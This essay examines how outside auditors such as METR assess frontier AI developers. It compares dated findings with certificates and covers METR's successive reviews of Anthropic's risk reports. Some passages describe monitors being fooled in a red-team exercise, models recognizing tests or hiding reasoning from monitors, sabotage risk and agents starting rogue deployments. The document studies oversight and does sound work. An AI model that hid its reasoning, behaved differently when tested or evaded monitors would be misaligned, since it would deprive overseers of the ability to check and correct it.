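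The evidence is strongest for METR's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 was likely more capable than the public models of the day. METR observed this directly, and Anthropic's scores supported it. The 212 scores are weaker evidence than so many scores would usually be, because they all came from Anthropic and METR did not report re-running them. If Anthropic had made the same mistake in all of them, adding more scores would not have revealed it.

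The evidence that the model lacked expert judgment is decent but weaker. Two tests and an interview supported this conclusion, but the model might have scored higher on the tests with a better setup. The interviewee also worked for a company that would benefit from the finding, since a model with poor judgment is further from the company's danger threshold.

METR's most important conclusion was that Mythos 5.1 probably couldn't "fully and reliably automate" frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Ten business days is only two weeks, and none of the three tasks was a project of that kind. METR therefore didn't measure this directly, but inferred from shorter tasks that the model lacked the foresight and judgment such projects need. The inference was sensible and cautiously worded.

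The evaluation doesn't show that Anthropic was within its own limits. METR wrote that it had not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. It also did not review the company's methods for calculating how much AI speeds up its work, although it suspected that staff had overestimated their productivity gains from an earlier model. Three weeks later, in its summary on Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) repeated the caveat about thresholds and added that it had not tried to assess the model's alignment.

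Summaries can easily omit these limits. At the start of the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic wrote that the risk from automated research remained low, that the model's effect on the pace of research was in line with current trends, and that METR's findings were "consistent with this assessment". That is fair for the overall picture, though findings can be consistent with a claim that the evaluator did not test. METR had also written that the speedrun result was consistent with an "above-trend increase in specific capabilities".

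### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants have had to report uncertain conclusions for much longer, and they use standard wording for two levels of confidence.

An accountant giving limited assurance states the conclusion in the negative, writing that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the report is materially wrong. To reach that conclusion, the accountant mostly asks questions and checks whether the figures make sense together. Companies often get limited assurance on half-year accounts and sustainability reports.

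An auditor giving reasonable assurance states a positive opinion, writing that "in our opinion" the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's financial position. For a sustainability report, the opinion is usually that the company prepared the information, in all material respects, in accordance with the stated criteria. The auditor has to do much more to justify this, such as testing the company's controls, checking samples against original documents and getting confirmation from outsiders. Annual audits of company accounts give reasonable assurance. Accountants describe this level of assurance as high but not absolute, and it can fail, as it did when EY approved Wirecard's accounts for years.

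An auditor who barely looked could truthfully use the negative wording and write that nothing had come to its attention. Accounting standards address this by specifying the work the accountant must do and requiring the report to summarize it. Frontier AI has no settled standard of this kind, so readers have less reason to rely on the same wording there unless the auditor describes the work in detail.

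Brundage and colleagues borrow the term "limited assurance" for the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels. The term would also suit METR's work on Mythos 5.1. METR could have written that nothing it saw in ten business days of testing, or in the material Anthropic supplied, led it to believe that the model could automate research projects lasting several weeks. To state positively that the model could not do this, METR would have needed tests on projects of that length, or detailed records of staff trying to hand such projects to the model.

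### Which claims an auditor can test

The table ranks common claims about AI developers from easiest to hardest to test. The order is a judgment, and a claim could move up or down if a company's records are very good or bad.

| Claim | What would test it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The company has a written release policy | Reading the policy | Staff may ignore it |
| Staff followed the policy for one named release | Dated records, interviews and a re-run of some tests | Someone may have altered the records |
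| The model can do a certain dangerous task | One verified success | The model may have copied a leaked answer |
| The safeguards stop most attacks of a known type | A large, varied sample of attacks | Attackers may invent a new type |
| The model can't do a certain dangerous task | Long and skilled attempts to draw the skill out | Better prompts or tools may succeed later |
| The model almost never misbehaves in real use | Monitoring of real use, supported by tests | The monitor may miss cases, and the model may recognize tests |
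| The company has no undisclosed models | An account of all its computing power | The company controls most of the evidence |
| The risk of catastrophe is low | A structured argument that draws on all of the above | Nobody may have thought of the route by which it happens |

A claim can be much easier to prove than its denial. An auditor may need only an afternoon to show that a model can do something dangerous, but months of work may not be enough to show that it can't.

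The claims near the top are also the least informative, and a company that wants an easy audit can fill the scope with them. The second row is still useful, though. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an auditor concluding that it reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure for one deployment. Few outsiders can currently say that about any frontier developer.

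The claim in the last row differs from the others because an auditor can't run trials of it. Companies have released many models without a catastrophe, but even 100 such releases, treated as independent trials, would not rule out a 3% chance of catastrophe per release, which is far too high. The next model will also be more capable than the earlier ones, so their record is a poor guide to it.

Companies therefore have to argue for low risk from several separate claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August uses eight main claims in its case on misaligned models in high-stakes settings. An auditor can partly test the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another claim is that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient. An auditor could refute it by finding one serious threat the company had missed, but no test can show that the analysis is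 complete. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

Some of the claims have several independent lines of support, so one weak piece of evidence doesn't necessarily undermine the whole argument. But an overall verdict of "low risk" doesn't show which parts the auditor tested and which it merely found plausible. The audit would be more useful if it gave a separate conclusion on each claim, with the evidence for it, and labeled the overall verdict as a judgment.

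## A dated finding and a certificate compared

An auditor's finding describes the past. When METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low, it was referring to the models and their risk as of July 15, 2026. People use a certificate to judge the present, as when a shopper sees an organic certificate on a bakery wall and assumes today's bread is organic, although the inspector may have last visited in the spring.

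That assumption is reasonable only if something connects the inspection to today's bread. Certification schemes usually rely on six things:

- an agreed standard, so that the mark means the same in every shop;
- an object that stays much as the inspector found it;
- an issuer that has something to lose if the mark is wrong;
- a fixed term, after which the holder has to qualify again;
- surveillance visits during the term;
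- a way to withdraw the mark early.

A finding can do without most of these, because readers can see its date and discount it accordingly.

### Frontier developers against the six conditions

There is no agreed standard for how safe a frontier model must be. Cotra writes that no company publishes a set of safety claims covering all the important questions about loss of control. She thinks the field needs far more concrete evidence about the risk before it can write technical standards and enforce them uniformly across the industry.

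Evaluators have a standard, AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues call the first for frontier AI evaluation. It governs how evaluators work, including by requiring them to disclose conflicts of interest, but it doesn't set how safe a developer has to be.

The developers may write a standard themselves. OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body in September 2026, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the body would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had first wanted federal oversight.

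A shared standard would at least let buyers compare companies, which is hard while each company writes its own framework. But the members might settle on requirements they all already meet. FINRA answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and an AI version without such a supervisor would be much weaker.

Frontier models also change too quickly. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026 and released Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 69 days later. Even an audit at the lowest AI Assurance Level takes a few weeks to a few months, so an auditor could finish examining one model just as the next comes out. However, developers often let business customers stay on a fixed version for a while. A fixed version with fixed filters and tools is probably the frontier developer's product best suited to a certificate.

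Who issues a certificate is also a problem. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord calls for outside assessments without defining who is qualified to do them or what independence requires. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Avani Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap she describes is real. Without an accreditation program for frontier AI auditors, a careless auditor risks little more than its reputation.

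Fixed terms, surveillance visits and withdrawal are easier to arrange, because a developer and an auditor could write them into a contract. Evaluators with employee-like access would notice changes sooner than an inspector who visits once a year. After reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR promised a further update if changes in the corrected report materially affected its opinions. This is a rough equivalent of withdrawal, except that nobody would notify a customer who had relied on the earlier review.

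### ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2

The certificates that frontier developers hold cover how the companies manage AI and protect data. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures a company uses to handle AI risks. Anda Bologa writes for CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, that companies must assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Private certification bodies do the audits, not the standards organization, and a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for those bodies since 2025.

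This scheme meets the six conditions reasonably well. Certificates of this kind normally last three years, with annual surveillance audits. *Volume IX · ISO/IEC 42001:2023 · Edition 2026.1* (2026), a practitioner's reference guide, adds that an AI incident or a change of scope can lead to a special audit. A company's procedures usually change slowly enough for this schedule to work.

SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a service company's controls over its systems and customers' data. Strictly speaking, it isn't a certificate. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year. If the control is a lock on the server room, a Type 1 report shows that the company had fitted a suitable lock by June 1. A Type 2 report also shows, as far as the accountant's samples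 can, that staff kept the door locked all year.

The largest developers hold both kinds of document, with different scopes:

- OpenAI says its ISO/IEC 42001 system covers its consumer and business AI products and models. Its latest SOC 2 Type 2 report runs from July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026, according to the trust portal where OpenAI offers it to customers. It covers the API (the interface for software developers) and ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Team.
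- Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001 and both types of SOC 2 report for commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API. It has a separate page for consumer products.
- Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* gives the scope of Google's certificate as Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app.

Bologa also names Amazon's AWS, Microsoft and IBM as holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

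None of these documents shows that a model is safe. OpenAI's SOC 2 report covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, so it may help a bank decide whether to trust OpenAI with its data, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT would help someone write malware. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) marks a product as in scope when the controls assessed under a framework cover it, which doesn't mean that an auditor tested the product's answers.

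ISO/IEC 42001 comes closer to the subject, but Google Cloud notes that it does not mandate specific AI controls. A company could follow an excellent procedure for assessing risks and then decide to accept a very large one. Bologa writes that the certificate can't guarantee, for example, that ChatGPT is always accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude. Anthropic held its certificate when Mythos 5 affected real people and organizations during the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise. The incident did not contradict the certificate, which did not cover that kind of behavior.

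Anthropic (2025) announced the certificate as "independent validation" that the company had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. That description is fair if readers notice the word "framework". In a longer document about its safety measures, Anthropic lists external certifications right after pre-deployment testing, so readers could easily mistake them for the same kind of evidence. Schellman issued the certificate when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was Anthropic's best public model, and on the usual schedule it would stay valid until early 2028.

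### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants, shows the harm that can result when people mistake approval of a quality system for approval of a product. EU law placed the implants in its highest-risk class of medical device, and PIP had to appoint an auditor for its quality system before it could sell them in the EU. It chose TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company. In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had used industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. Some 300,000 women had received the implants, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017).

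Elisabeth Schmitt had received PIP breast implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after PIP was found to have used the wrong silicone. PIP was insolvent by then, so she claimed €40,000 from TÜV. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the wrong silicone if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the law had required TÜV to do.

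In *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that TÜV had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine implants or read the manufacturer's business records. But if TÜV had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations, including determining whether the certification could remain in place.

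The court also held that TÜV's role was to protect patients. But it left national courts to decide, under their own law, when TÜV would owe patients compensation, as Palmer and Campbell (2017) stress in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*. The German court rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017, but a Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021.

Patients therefore relied on a mark meant to protect them, although the rules did not generally require TÜV to inspect the implants themselves. DW's article reflects this confusion when it describes TÜV as having certified the implants "as safe". It also reports that the EU court had cleared TÜV of liability, but the court had left that question open. The EU has since tightened its rules, and bodies like TÜV must now test samples and make unannounced visits at least once every five years.

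An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor is in a similar position to TÜV, because it can confirm that a developer has a procedure for testing models without testing any models. PIP deceived its auditor, and nobody has shown that an AI developer has done anything comparable. But even an honest company can follow a good process and produce a dangerous model. Bologa reports that Europe's standards bodies published their first standard for complying with the EU AI Act in July 2026, and that standard also concerns how companies organize and document their quality controls.

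### How a finding ages

METR's review of the July 15 models appeared 113 days later, on November 5. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and four days after the review it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. These releases did not make METR's conclusion about the July models any less true, but the conclusion did not cover Anthropic's latest model even on the day it was published.

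The delay was partly due to eleven weeks of careful work, and METR reduced the problem by publishing its October assessment on the same day.

Anthropic's own view was also changing. On November 6, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had just told investors it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it, though she had seen only the public version of METR's assessment.

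A finding can go out of date even if the developer changes nothing, since better prompts may reveal a skill that earlier testers missed. It can also depend on what other models can do. For example, in spring 2026 a METR researcher, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitoring systems with modest effort. But METR (2026) judged that this would be very hard for the models of the time, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. That judgment would no longer hold for a model that could plan the attack without writing anything down, even if Anthropic's monitors stayed the same.

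### Validity conditions

Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state its validity conditions, the facts that must stay true for readers to keep relying on it. They suggest naming the model version, the safety configuration and how the company makes the model available, along with criteria for which changes require a new evaluation. The finding should lapse automatically when an important condition fails.

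An audit finding needs to specify more than the model version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organizations must apply for Mythos. A finding about Fable's safeguards therefore doesn't apply to Mythos. Anthropic had also recently expanded the programs through which organizations can get Mythos, and such a change can alter the risk of misuse even if the model stays the same.

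Some assessments have limited their findings to models up to a certain capability. METR's May 2026 review covered Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model". This limit works well for the risk that AI automates research, because a weaker model is less able to do so, but it would work badly for misalignment, because a weaker model may be more deceptive or careless. In 2025 Anthropic extended its argument about sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to future models, but only within what METR called "a specified scope of applicability".

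An auditor could list the events that suspend each type of finding:

| Event | Findings to suspend |
|---|---|
| The company trains the model further | Its abilities and behavior |
| The company changes a filter | How well the safeguards work |
| The model gets new tools, internet access or permissions | The harm its actions could cause |
| Many more people get access | The risk of misuse |
| Someone publishes a better way to draw out skills | Claims that the model can't do something |
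| A thief copies the weights | Any conclusion that relies on the company's safeguards |
| The company rewrites its safety framework | Whether it follows its current policy |
| A serious incident occurs | Every claim the incident calls into question |

Suspension is better than permanent withdrawal in most of these cases, because many changes turn out to be harmless and the auditor can then restore the finding.

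The hardest part is deciding how large a change has to be before a finding lapses. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this for AI. The auditor could at least choose a number in advance. Suppose the company treats a model as dangerous if it solves 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and the current version solves 20%. The finding that it is below the limit could lapse when an updated version reaches 35%, leaving time for a new audit. If the auditor waits until the update is ready to launch, the company will have a strong interest in a higher number.

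### Continuous monitoring

Brundage and colleagues propose matching how often something is checked to how quickly it changes. Auditors would examine slow-changing areas, such as governance and security, once or twice a year. A training run, a release or an incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as the model's behavior and configuration. For example, it might send the public model the same few thousand questions every day and alert the auditor if the answers shifted.

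The alarm's threshold has to balance false alarms against delays in detecting real changes. If the software tracks 50 measures a day, and each has a 5% chance of triggering an alarm when nothing has changed, the auditor would get two or three false alarms a day and would soon ignore them. Reducing that chance to 1 in 10,000 would cut false alarms to about two a year, but the software would take longer to detect a small, real change. For example, if a failure rate doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, a test of 1,000 questions a day would show about two failures a day instead of one, and it could take a week or two to distinguish the increase from chance.

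The developer could also train its model to do well on questions that never change, so the auditor should replace some of them regularly. The developer would also have to connect the models its staff use internally.

### Two versions of the same conclusion

Suppose an auditor has tested the safeguards on an imaginary company's chatbot. A properly bounded conclusion might read:

> From October 5 to October 30, 2026, the auditor tested whether the safeguards on version 4.2 of Company X's public chatbot block requests for help with cyberattacks. Testers made 3,000 attempts using 12 known types of attack, and the safeguards blocked 2,940. The auditor relied on the company's statement that it had supplied the version in public use. The auditor did not test internal models or protection against theft. This finding lapses if the company changes the model, its filters or its tools, if a new attack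 succeeds in more than 5% of attempts, or on January 31, 2027, whichever comes first.

An overclaiming version might read:

> After a rigorous independent audit, the auditor certifies that Company X's AI is secure against misuse by hackers.

| Bounded version | Overclaiming version | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| "version 4.2 of Company X's public chatbot" | "Company X's AI" | Includes models that nobody tested |
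| "12 known types of attack" | "misuse by hackers" | Includes attacks that nobody has invented yet |
| "blocked 2,940" of 3,000 | "secure" | Hides 60 successful attacks |
| "relied on the company's statement" | "rigorous independent audit" | Hides what the auditor took on trust |
| Dates of the tests and a date of expiry | No dates | Lets the company quote the sentence for years |
| "tested" | "certifies" | Implies a standard, later checks and a way to withdraw the mark |

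The missing number matters. The safeguards blocked 98% of attempts, but if each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, someone who tries 50 times has about a 64% chance of getting through at least once.

A company's press office could make a dated finding read like a certificate, without the auditor's help, by leaving out the scope and expiry date. The audit contract should therefore require the company to include both whenever it quotes the conclusion. Auditors can also make the date hard to miss, as METR did by putting the assessment window at the top of its first Frontier Risk Report.

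### The case for certifying anyway

Few buyers will read a paragraph of conditions, let alone a full audit report. A hospital's purchasing department wants to know whether it can sign the contract. Bologa argues that ISO/IEC 42001 is becoming AI's first global trust mark because it gives nervous corporate customers some evidence of outside examination, while governments struggle to offer a workable alternative. Insurers also need a result they can use. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audits in their purchasing requirements and to settle quickly which AI risks insurers may exclude from their policies.

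A better argument for certificates than convenience is that buyers will go on choosing by brand and marketing if nobody certifies anything until the science is settled. A certificate that a company can lose also gives it a reason to maintain its controls between audits. Standards improve through use, since failures such as PIP's show where the rules were too loose.

But a simple mark helps buyers only if it separates better products from worse ones. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, AWS and IBM all hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so the certificate can't help anyone choose between them. It may separate them from smaller vendors, but that partly reflects budget, since Bologa says smaller vendors could struggle to pay for consultants and auditors. A mark can also stop buyers from asking further questions. Desai warns that customers might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement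 if major risks fall outside the scope.

Insurers probably need a simple mark less than other buyers do. Many business policies run for a year and require the customer to report important changes, which fits well with a dated finding with validity conditions. An insurer also has to set a price, and a failure rate is more useful for that than a pass.

A sensible compromise is to certify things that change slowly, such as security controls and release procedures, and to issue short-lived findings about models. Desai describes a partial example, a new offering from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, an AI insurance company. It combines a SOC 2 report with AIUC-1, a certification that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. This is far more frequent than a three-year cycle, but a model that stays current for only 69 days could still be released and replaced between two tests.

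Buyers could still get a signal short enough for a product page, as long as it included the product tested, the result and the date: "Chatbot 4.2: safeguards blocked 98% of known hacking attacks in tests; valid until January 31, 2027, unless the product changes."

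## Published methods and repeated rounds

An auditor with no legal mandate has to persuade readers to accept its conclusions, and most of them will never see inside the company. A good reputation helps, but readers need a method they can inspect to judge whether a particular report is right.

When an auditor publishes its method, a statistician can object that a survey of 16 people proves little, and a buyer can compare two developers that took the same tests. Anyone can compare this year's criteria with last year's to see whether the company improved or the auditor relaxed the criteria.

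For example, Cotra compared Anthropic's published definition with METR's public estimate and concluded that Anthropic had crossed its acceleration threshold. She works at METR, so she isn't a complete outsider, but any reader could have made the same comparison and said exactly where they disagreed. Readers couldn't have done this if METR had written only that the pace of research was worrying.

Publishing methods in detail also lets critics find the auditor's mistakes, which gives the auditor a good reason to be careful.

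### What to publish

Six things belong in the public record of an audit, even when some of the findings have to stay confidential.

| Item | What it should contain | What outsiders can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The claims, the thresholds and the meaning of each grade | See whether the bar moved between rounds |
| Procedure | Dates, staff time, tests, interviews and how the auditor chose its samples | Repeat the work elsewhere, or notice a missing step |
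| Evidence table | Each claim, the evidence for it and who produced that evidence | Find the claims that rest on the company's word |
| Redaction log | Where the company removed something, why, and whether a conclusion depended on it | Decide how far to discount the conclusion |
| Dissent | What the members of the team who disagreed believed, and why | See how close the decision was |
| Changes between versions | What the auditor altered after the company commented | See whether the company softened the report |

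The auditor should set the criteria before starting work. If it defines a "significant" problem only after seeing the results, it can choose a definition that gives the verdict it wants.

METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk covers much of this list. METR split the company's argument into 16 claims and graded each one, so a skeptical reader can see which to examine first. It agreed with 14 and "mostly" agreed with two: that Claude Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and that the model was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

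METR also published an assessment of Anthropic's redactions. The assessment covered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report.

Dissent is probably the hardest item to publish, because a unanimous report looks more authoritative. But a conclusion that split the audit team three to two is much weaker than one the whole team agreed on, and readers can't know about the split unless the auditor tells them.

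### AEF-1, STREAM and METR's own approach

Two standards already cover part of what evaluators and companies should disclose. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes AEF-1 as a standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. STREAM covers what companies should share to show that their own evaluations are rigorous. At that time, it focused on chemical and biological weapons. METR staff contributed to both standards.

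Suppose a company reports that its model scored 40% on a test about growing a dangerous virus. STREAM addresses this kind of report. To judge it, a reader would want to know which step in making a weapon the questions cover, how the company scored the answers, and how well human experts do. If an outside group re-runs the test, the reader would also want to know who paid the group, which version of the model it received, and whether it could publish a bad result. AEF-1's three headings cover these questions about the outside group.

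A report can document its tests well even if the evaluator isn't independent, and the reverse is also possible. A company might document its test perfectly but hire an evaluator that can't publish without the company's permission, while an independent evaluator might disclose all its funding but barely explain its tests. Disclosing methods or funding also doesn't make the test itself a good one.

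STREAM's approach will be harder to extend to loss of control. A model's score on a biology test can be compared with a biologist's, but there is no obvious human score to compare with a model's result on a test for scheming.

METR published its own approach in October 2026. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* divides the subject into three areas, with a proposal for each:

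- For alignment, METR wants to analyze incidents inside the company and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment.
- For control, it wants to find out whether the company's internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
- For AI research, it wants to measure how much automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities.

METR also published its approach to working with companies on projects that the public might rely on. Its November reports on Anthropic link to this approach when they explain which redactions METR could disclose, so readers can compare what METR promised with what it did. However, METR started its work on acceleration at Anthropic on August 12, about two months before it published the approach. The document therefore can't count as a plan fixed in advance for that assessment, though it will be a better check on METR's next one.

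Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. This would partly address Cotra's complaint that companies don't make structured claims an outsider could test, because a company would have to write some before the evaluation could begin. It would also make rounds easier to compare, because the evaluator could repeat the same test if the company made the same claim about its next model.

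### Gaming, secrecy and changing tests

A developer that knows the test can train its model to pass it. The usual solution is to publish the procedure and hold back the test items. Driving examiners, for example, announce which maneuvers a learner must perform but not which streets the test will use. For a hacking test, an auditor could publish the types of target, the time limit, the tools, the scoring rule and a few retired tasks, and keep the live tasks private.

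To let readers check later that it hasn't swapped the tasks, the auditor can publish a cryptographic hash of the task files before testing begins. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a different hash. When the auditor releases the retired tasks, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that these are the original files.

METR ended its October 2025 review with a canary string, a unique run of characters that helps keep a document out of training data only if the developer filters for it.

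Keeping test items private also doesn't stop a developer from training on similar ones. This does limited damage to a test of ability, since a model that has practiced many hacking tasks has probably become better at hacking. It is a much bigger problem for a test of honesty, because the model may learn to behave well only in situations that resemble the test. Auditors should therefore keep a larger share of their alignment tests private than of their capability tests, and vary the format between rounds.

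Companies also object that the details are confidential, which is often true of the data but much less often of the method. In its October 2025 review, METR published an "assurance checklist" of assumptions it had asked Anthropic to confirm, but left out Anthropic's answers. One assumption was that the model had not been seen trying to make evaluation results misleading at any point in training, and another was that METR had enough access to get the model's best performance. Readers can see what METR asked and suggest what it missed. They can also compare the questions across companies, because METR had used a similar list with OpenAI for GPT-5.

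A public report can sometimes summarize confidential evidence without revealing it. METR recommended that Anthropic summarize some redacted material on how it had ruled out dramatic differences in ability between models. The final public report disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used for training. The figure stayed private, but readers learned what kind of evidence supported the claim.

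An auditor can also publish its confidentiality rules. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality and restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. Companies can use these rules to judge whether their information will be safe. The restrictions also mean that fewer colleagues can see the evidence and catch mistakes in it.

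Published methods and repeated rounds don't help much when a company redacts most of the important evidence, as Anthropic did in November 2026. A reader can then judge whether METR asked sensible questions but not whether it interpreted the answers correctly.

Changing the tests creates a different problem, since scores from different tests aren't comparable. But auditors can't keep the same tests forever. To estimate how long a task AI agents can complete, METR originally used tasks that mostly took human contractors eight hours or less. By late 2025, frontier models could complete many of them, and METR was building longer ones.

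The best solution is to run the old and new tests together for one round. Suppose a model scores 80% on the old test and 50% on a harder new one, and next year's model scores 60% on the new test. Someone who knew only the 80% and the 60% would think that ability had fallen, but the overlapping round shows that scores on the new test rose from 50% to 60%.

Repeating some tasks from one round to the next also helps. METR used Budget NanoGPT Speedrun and its test of conceptual argument on Claude Mythos 5.1, and three weeks later included both in a set of five tasks for Claude Opus 5.5. METR had ten business days of access each time. Readers therefore have a reasonable basis for comparing the two models on those two tasks.

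A developer may also change its own criteria by rewriting its safety framework between rounds. If it does, the auditor should judge the next model against both versions, so that readers know whether the developer would still have passed under the old one.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports repeatedly, which makes it possible to see what a later round adds.

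| Published | Subject | Evidence METR worked from |
|---|---|---|
| October 28, 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted drafts, internal materials, written answers and interviews |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other materials |
| May 8, 2026 | Automated research, in the February 2026 report | Non-public materials, including some from an earlier review |
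| October 20, 2026 | Misalignment, in the August 2026 report | Anthropic's internal report only |
| November 5, 2026 | Automated research, in the August 2026 report | The private report and extensive other non-public data |

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe the first report in the series, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for possible future obligations under Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic published it with reviews by METR and by Anthropic's own staff.

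METR started work on August 20 and reviewed the final draft of October 26, so the company had time to respond to criticism. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version listed nine minor and three significant ones, some of them new. A reader who saw only the final count would underestimate how much the review changed the report.

The most useful correction concerned the model's written reasoning. A model penalized in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to hide them, which makes monitors that read its reasoning less reliable. Anthropic indicated in its checklist answers that this kind of training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A developer can make this kind of error without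 being dishonest.

METR also wanted to check the answers against interviews with employees who hadn't seen them. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but it had interviewed only one person by publication, so the check was very limited.

METR's remaining doubts were mostly about whether Opus 4 could recognize a test, or pursue a bad goal, without writing anything down. METR thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule this out, but still agreed that the risk was low, partly because the model's abilities were so limited. Its recommendations included testing whether a model can distinguish an evaluation from real use.

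METR raised the same doubt five months later in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6. It again disagreed mainly with Anthropic's alignment assessment, which it thought might have been weakened by the model recognizing that it was being tested. METR also knew of some mild misbehavior that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

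One review can identify a weakness, but a second review is needed to show that the weakness has lasted. A lasting weakness doesn't prove that Anthropic ignored METR's advice, since test recognition is a hard problem.

METR's reasons for reassurance also changed between the two reviews. In October 2025 it relied partly on the model being weak, and in March 2026 partly on weeks of uneventful public use. It relied on public experience again in May, when it accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but not the evidence for it. Neither reason will apply to a strong model that the company uses only internally.

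By August 2026, Anthropic had changed its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", although it noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". The difference between these labels had seemed unimportant in October 2025, when METR's review described the risk from Opus 4 as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the main text. A company's auditors need to define both labels once its main reported change is a move from one to the other.

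A later round can be less thorough than an earlier one. Jurkovic and colleagues called their October 20 review of the misalignment section "relatively lightweight". It relied only on Anthropic's report, whereas a year earlier METR could question staff and request further evidence.

The November 5 review was much deeper and added the most. In May, METR had objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. For the November review, METR had data on the speedup. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July 15 models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

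These two conclusions are compatible, because an early warning must come before the danger to be useful. But a reader who followed only METR's overall verdicts on risk in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026 would have seen METR agree with Anthropic four times and missed the change.

Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says he was wrong to be skeptical of periodic risk reports at first. Anthropic had disclosed a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming, though his favorable view assumes the company didn't silently leave out the worst. He also says he had to read 186 pages, almost all of them new. A short list of changes since the last report would help less patient readers.

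### Four companies in one exercise

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, applied one process to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. METR requested the same kinds of access and information from each company and organized its analysis around whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to do harm. It had no established template, so it worked out the process with staff at the companies.

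METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make them highly robust against attempts to stop them.

This was a conclusion about the industry, and METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. Readers therefore lost one of the main advantages of a common method. METR's caution is understandable, since it depends on good relations with the companies, and a company that expected to come last might not take part. But customers and governments have to deal with individual companies. METR could have published a little more without ranking anyone, such as the same few facts about each company's monitoring.

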